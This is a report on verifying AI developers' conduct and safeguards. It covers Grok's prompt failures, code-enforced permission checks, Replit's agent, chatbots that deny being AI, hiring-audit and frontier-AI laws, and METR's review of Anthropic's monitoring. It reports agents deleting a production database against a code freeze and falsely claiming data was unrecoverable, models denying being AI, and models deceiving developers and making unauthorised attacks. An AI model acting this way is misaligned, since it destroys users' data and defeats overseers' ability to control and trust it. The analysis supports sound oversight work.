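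xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The result, by xAI's account, was that Grok echoed extremist posts when it should have declined to answer or responded responsibly.

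The published prompts did contain a warning sign. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone following the repository could have objected before the failure. On 10 July the software developer Simon Willison suggested that this line helped cause the failure, as did another telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

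Two days later, after xAI had blamed different lines, Willison found that the sentence about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. The prompts also did not show the code update that had brought it back. If xAI's explanation is right, the public could not have spotted the immediate cause, and Willison reached the wrong diagnosis despite reading the published material carefully. Outsiders cannot rule out that the lines he blamed also contributed, because only xAI could run the experiments to check.

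Willison observed that xAI copied its prompts to the repository by hand, and recommended updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. This would prevent some omissions, but a copy of the main prompt file would still leave out text that other code adds before the model receives it. A better record would contain the complete instructions the model received, excluding users' messages, and show when each version took effect. Without such a record, a changed prompt can be as hard to trace as an unannounced update to a hosted model.

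Even a complete record would not have shown readers how Grok would react. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt change alone, because small prompt changes do not make other companies' models praise Nazis. On this view, the prompt triggered a weakness caused by how xAI had trained or safeguarded the model.

Another problem that month supports Bicking's point. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts first. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, so it looked for what its maker might think. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and published the change on GitHub, but readers had to question Grok to find out whether it worked.

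### Instructions and enforced limits

A language model produces text, and when it works as an agent, a surrounding program carries out any commands in that text. Suppose the bank uses such an agent to tidy its customer records and writes "ask before deleting" in the system prompt. That instruction becomes part of the input and makes the model less likely to issue a delete command without asking, but if the model issues one anyway, the surrounding program deletes the records.

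The bank could instead put a permission check in the code that performs the deletion:

```
def delete_table(name):
    if not officer_has_approved(name):
        return "blocked"
    database.delete(name)
```

The second line checks for an approval that a loan officer has recorded in a separate system, which the agent cannot change. Without one, the function returns "blocked" before reaching the last line. The result is the same whether the model misinterpreted the instruction, lost track of it in a long conversation or treated the deletion as urgent.

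Outsiders can learn much more from published source code about the check in the code than about the instruction to the model. An expert can read the check's function and establish that it deletes nothing without approval. The instruction "ask before deleting" shows what the bank wanted, but the expert has to run the model to find out how often it follows the instruction.

Testing can only estimate how often the agent ignores the instruction. If it does so once in 500 times, 100 tests have an 82% chance of finding no violation, since 0.998¹⁰⁰ is about 0.82. The bank would need about 1,500 tests with no violations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 500. Those tests would also have to resemble the agent's real work, and the bank would have to repeat them whenever the model or the prompt changed.

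The permission check covers only deletions that go through this function, so the expert must also confirm that the agent's account has no other way to delete records. The check also does not test whether the officer was right to approve a deletion. Many instructions have no equivalent in code. For example, a programmer cannot write a simple condition that blocks every misleading answer.

### The Replit incident

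In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people build programs by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The agent also had written instructions to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). It still deleted his production database, the one that holds an application's live data.

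The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version could not restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). He suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or lacked information about the available options.

When asked why it had deleted the database, the agent replied that it had "panicked". Many news reports repeated this explanation, but language models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The deletion is well established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it and called it unacceptable.

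Masad's main remedy was to automatically separate development databases, which programmers use for building and testing, from production databases. He said this would prevent such deletions "categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. An agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete live data, however badly it follows instructions. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk. That mode would be an enforced limit only if it removed the agent's ability to make changes, rather than just instructing it not to.

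Before the incident, someone reviewing Replit's system could have identified the risk by noticing that the agent had access to the production database and that only written instructions stopped it from deleting the data. They would not have needed to predict that the agent would ignore a code freeze. For finding this kind of risk, access to the code and permissions is more useful than many tests in which the agent happened to follow its instructions.

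### Do chatbots admit to being AI?

Lawmakers expect people to know when they are dealing with a machine. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models disclose that they are AI when asked. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The researchers tested six models in text conversations: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's Chat V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next and Hume's EVI. They asked each model 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into clear disclosures, evasive replies and denials, and people checked a sample of its decisions. Only clear disclosures counted as success.

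The system prompts fell into four groups, and the results depended heavily on which one the operator used:

| What the system prompt told the model | How often it disclosed that it was AI |
|---|---|
| To be a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most models, much less often for EVI |
| To play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| To play the person and stay in character | Lower still |
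| To play the person and not admit to being AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The role-play result is the most worrying for ordinary use, because users can be misled even if the operator doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A company that gives its customer service bot a name and an age to make it friendlier might also cause it to deny being a machine. One model in the study, playing a character called Marcus, claimed to be "just a regular guy".

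Gausen and colleagues also tried adding the rule "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the system prompt. When the same prompt told the model to hide what it was, the model disclosed that it was an AI in fewer than 25% of cases. A conflicting instruction elsewhere in the prompt can therefore defeat the rule most of the time, and an auditor who found the rule in a published prompt could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the system complied with it.

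The researchers also asked GPT-4o and EVI the questions in synthetic speech, using six voices. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results varied. A company that tested only the written version of its chatbot would therefore not know how the telephone version behaves.

These figures describe models that were no longer new when the study appeared in March 2026, so they don't show how the newest models behave. Each test was a single question and answer in English, whereas a real user might persist. But the results show that good behaviour under a standard prompt is poor evidence of behaviour under another, so an auditor has to test the prompts that deployers use.

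A false answer does not necessarily break the law. A clear label on the screen could be enough notice under Article 50 of the AI Act, even if the chatbot claimed to be Marcus. The label is a kind of enforced limit, because ordinary code displays it regardless of what the model writes.

Gausen and colleagues nevertheless want disclosure to be part of the model's own behaviour. The company that deploys a chatbot controls what appears on the screen and can leave the label out, by mistake or to deceive. They suggest that developers train models to treat disclosure as a rule that a system prompt cannot change, or attach a filter that detects questions about identity and blocks evasive answers. The filter would be code that belongs to the developer, so a deployer could not simply remove it, but it could still miss an unusual phrasing. None of these measures would help people who never think to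 ask, such as someone who answers the telephone and hears what sounds like a relative's voice.

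## Are published commitments and audit duties enforced?

A company can also deliberately depart from its documents, even when its software works as designed. It might skip a legally required audit or release a model that failed the company's own safety test. New York City, California and New York State have passed laws requiring companies to publish audits or safety policies. How useful those documents are depends on who checks them against what the companies do.

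### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023, long enough to have an enforcement record. An employer must commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit duty, though rejected applicants might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

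For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to candidates at 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The students could not establish that any particular employer was breaking the law, so it does not follow that about 95% of them were. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a ground for overriding other conclusions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description.

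An employer that combines a software score with an interview and a work sample needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each. It doesn't need one if all three count equally, even though the software rates applicants the same way. A visitor to the employer's website can't tell whether an audit is missing because the employer didn't need one, used no software, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

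Nearly all of the 18 audit reports gave impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The reports are therefore good evidence that the law gave job seekers very little information, but they do little to show that the other 373 employers broke it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report that called the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though these are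 not proven breaches. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Otherwise the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. State auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and only three were routed correctly. The department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, but an applicant who received no notice may not know that a tool was used. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

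The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could help most, since an inspector could check how much a score counts. But even with these changes, employers can still decide for themselves that they are exempt. DLA Piper, which advises employers on compliance, predicted more investigations and higher fines in 2026, though its prediction doesn't show that either happened. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost $547,500.

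### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to cover topics such as the developer's internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents, according to Brookings, a think tank. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and assessed catastrophic risks.

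The state leaves most of the detail to the developer. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model's hacking ability for two weeks but tests for only two days, it has broken the law, although no statute mentions such a test. A competitor that promised only "appropriate testing" could run the same two-day test with much less legal risk.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, though a public finding that a company had broken its safety framework might hurt the company more than the fine. No official has to approve the framework or test the model beforehand. The Attorney General would probably learn of a shortened test only from an employee, so the law's whistleblower protections may help enforcement more than the published documents do.

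Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds:

- tampering with a model that leads to serious harm;
- a catastrophic risk that comes to pass;
- loss of control over a model that leads to serious harm, such as an injury;
- a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.

Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the Claude models' break-ins injured nobody, so a company could argue that only the fourth category might apply. That category covers only deception that is aimed at the developer and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a stranger's database without hiding anything from its developer might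 fall outside all four categories.

The public can't find out how companies have interpreted these definitions. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that officials may share them with the governor, legislators and other agencies. Developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, and these are also confidential, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The office is due to report on incidents annually from January 2027, but according to ZwillGen, another law firm, the reports will contain only anonymised totals, so they won't show whether the Hugging Face attack was counted.

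New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's model closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California and defines catastrophic risk in the same way (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The enforcement arrangements differ:

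| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and, for some duties, the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

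The New York penalties are those the governor announced in December 2025, which Mondaq reported before the legislature passed the final amendments. The new office is the more important difference, because it can make rules and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, will enforce some of the duties itself. An agency with permanent staff could read frameworks routinely instead of waiting for an informant, although New York City's experience shows that having an agency is not enough.

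An early dispute over California's SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said the framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for any such model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied. To rule on the allegation, a court would first have to decide what the framework required, and only the Attorney General can bring the case.

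### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than the law requires, which gives outsiders more to check. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had in July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the February report rated this risk "very low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months. Its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons was therefore too favourable.

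Anthropic supports the misalignment rating with three claims: its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a model that attempted something catastrophic inside the company. The report also lists ways this argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

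In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

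A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, a 0.1% chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.0025%. If the next model has a 10% chance of succeeding instead of 0.1%, the risk rises a hundredfold to 0.25%, even though the model's aims and the monitoring haven't changed. METR's agreement is therefore reassuring about the July models but provides little evidence about their successors.

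Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what the monitors miss would help people evade them. But the omission gave readers of the public version too favourable an impression, which they could not have corrected by reading more carefully.

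METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, not the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its own conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review may have led to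 at least some correction.

The public and private versions differed again in the August report's section on research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, while the private version said it plausibly had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

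Anthropic has since given METR more access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. It can redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the missing material matters to a finding.

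Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the suspicion that it goes easy on the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its criticism and hope that the company or a government acts on it.

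### Standards that hold and standards that change

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to weak results on alignment tests. The model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task.

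OpenAI announced the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 at an awkward time, the day before its annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, is unconvinced by the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He gives the company credit but objects that no private firm should be making this decision. He also doubts OpenAI's openness about failures, since it apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

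The episode is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a release at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI applied a fixed standard, because outsiders don't know what score GPT-6.1 needed or how far it fell short. The same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. GPT-6.1 may have been considerably worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents, in which case GPT-6 Astra might have failed too.

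Anthropic changed its standard publicly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3, issued in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. The new version relies instead on published plans and regular risk reports, which include the documents METR reviewed.

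Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they do not replace the promise, which was meant for occasions when the company would rather not stop.

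Calvin also criticizes the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic keeps alongside its scaling policy. He calls it the weaker document and complains that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Amodei again defends it on grounds of flexibility. If the compliance framework is the document California can enforce, Anthropic can make an ambitious promise in its scaling policy and later withdraw it without breaking SB 53's rule that developers must follow their frameworks. A developer with two documents therefore has a reason to put its stricter promises in the one the state can't enforce.

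### Telling compliance from a quiet exception

Suppose a developer's framework, published on 1 March, allows the release of a model only if it deceives users in fewer than 2% of cases on a named test. On 10 June a new model scores 3.1%. The company could do several things next, and the public would see much the same outcome each time:

| What the company did | What the public sees | What a complete, dated record would add |
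|---|---|---|
| Retrained the model until it scored 1.8%, then released it | A model that meets the standard | Both scores and the retraining between them |
| Released it on 15 June as an exception | A model on sale | The failed test, the reason for the exception and who approved it |
| Raised the limit to 4% on 12 June and released it on 15 June | A model that meets the standard | That the new limit came after the failed test |
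| Repeated the test until one run gave 1.9% | A model that meets the standard | The number of runs and all their scores |

SB 53 helps with the raised limit by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In this example, the deadline would be 12 July, almost four weeks after the release. The law does not require the company to publish the failed score that preceded the change.

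A company could supply the missing dates without revealing sensitive details. Before each test, it could enter a hash of the model, the test and the pass mark in a public log like the one Apple uses for its server software, then add the result afterwards. Anyone could then check the order of events, and a regulator could demand the underlying files and compare them with the hashes. But nobody could tell from the log alone whether the company had left a test out. To check for omissions, someone with inside access would have to pick test runs at random and look for them in the log, much as METR used randomly chosen messages to check OpenAI's transcripts.

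Hiring tools need a simpler record. The city could require every employer that scores applicants with software to file an entry stating how much the score counts, even if the employer considers itself exempt. The employer that gives equal weight to its three criteria would have to say so, and an inspector could ask for a demonstration. An employer that used such software without filing an entry would be in breach, and could no longer explain a missing audit by claiming an unrecorded exemption.

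In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that AI developers' safety claims are ready for this kind of verification. She argues that companies rarely make claims definite enough to prove true or false, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Other researchers could see from a log that a model passed a deception test, but they would need the transcripts to judge whether the test measured deception or training had merely taught the model to pass it.

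Stricter enforcement could also lead companies to make vaguer promises, because developers choose their own wording and specific promises are easier to enforce. A deception rate of 3.1% would clearly break a promise to stay below 2%, but not a promise to "take deception seriously". A regulator could counter this by requiring every framework to name its tests and pass marks. New York's new office will have the power to make rules from January 2027, though it is not yet clear how far that power extends.
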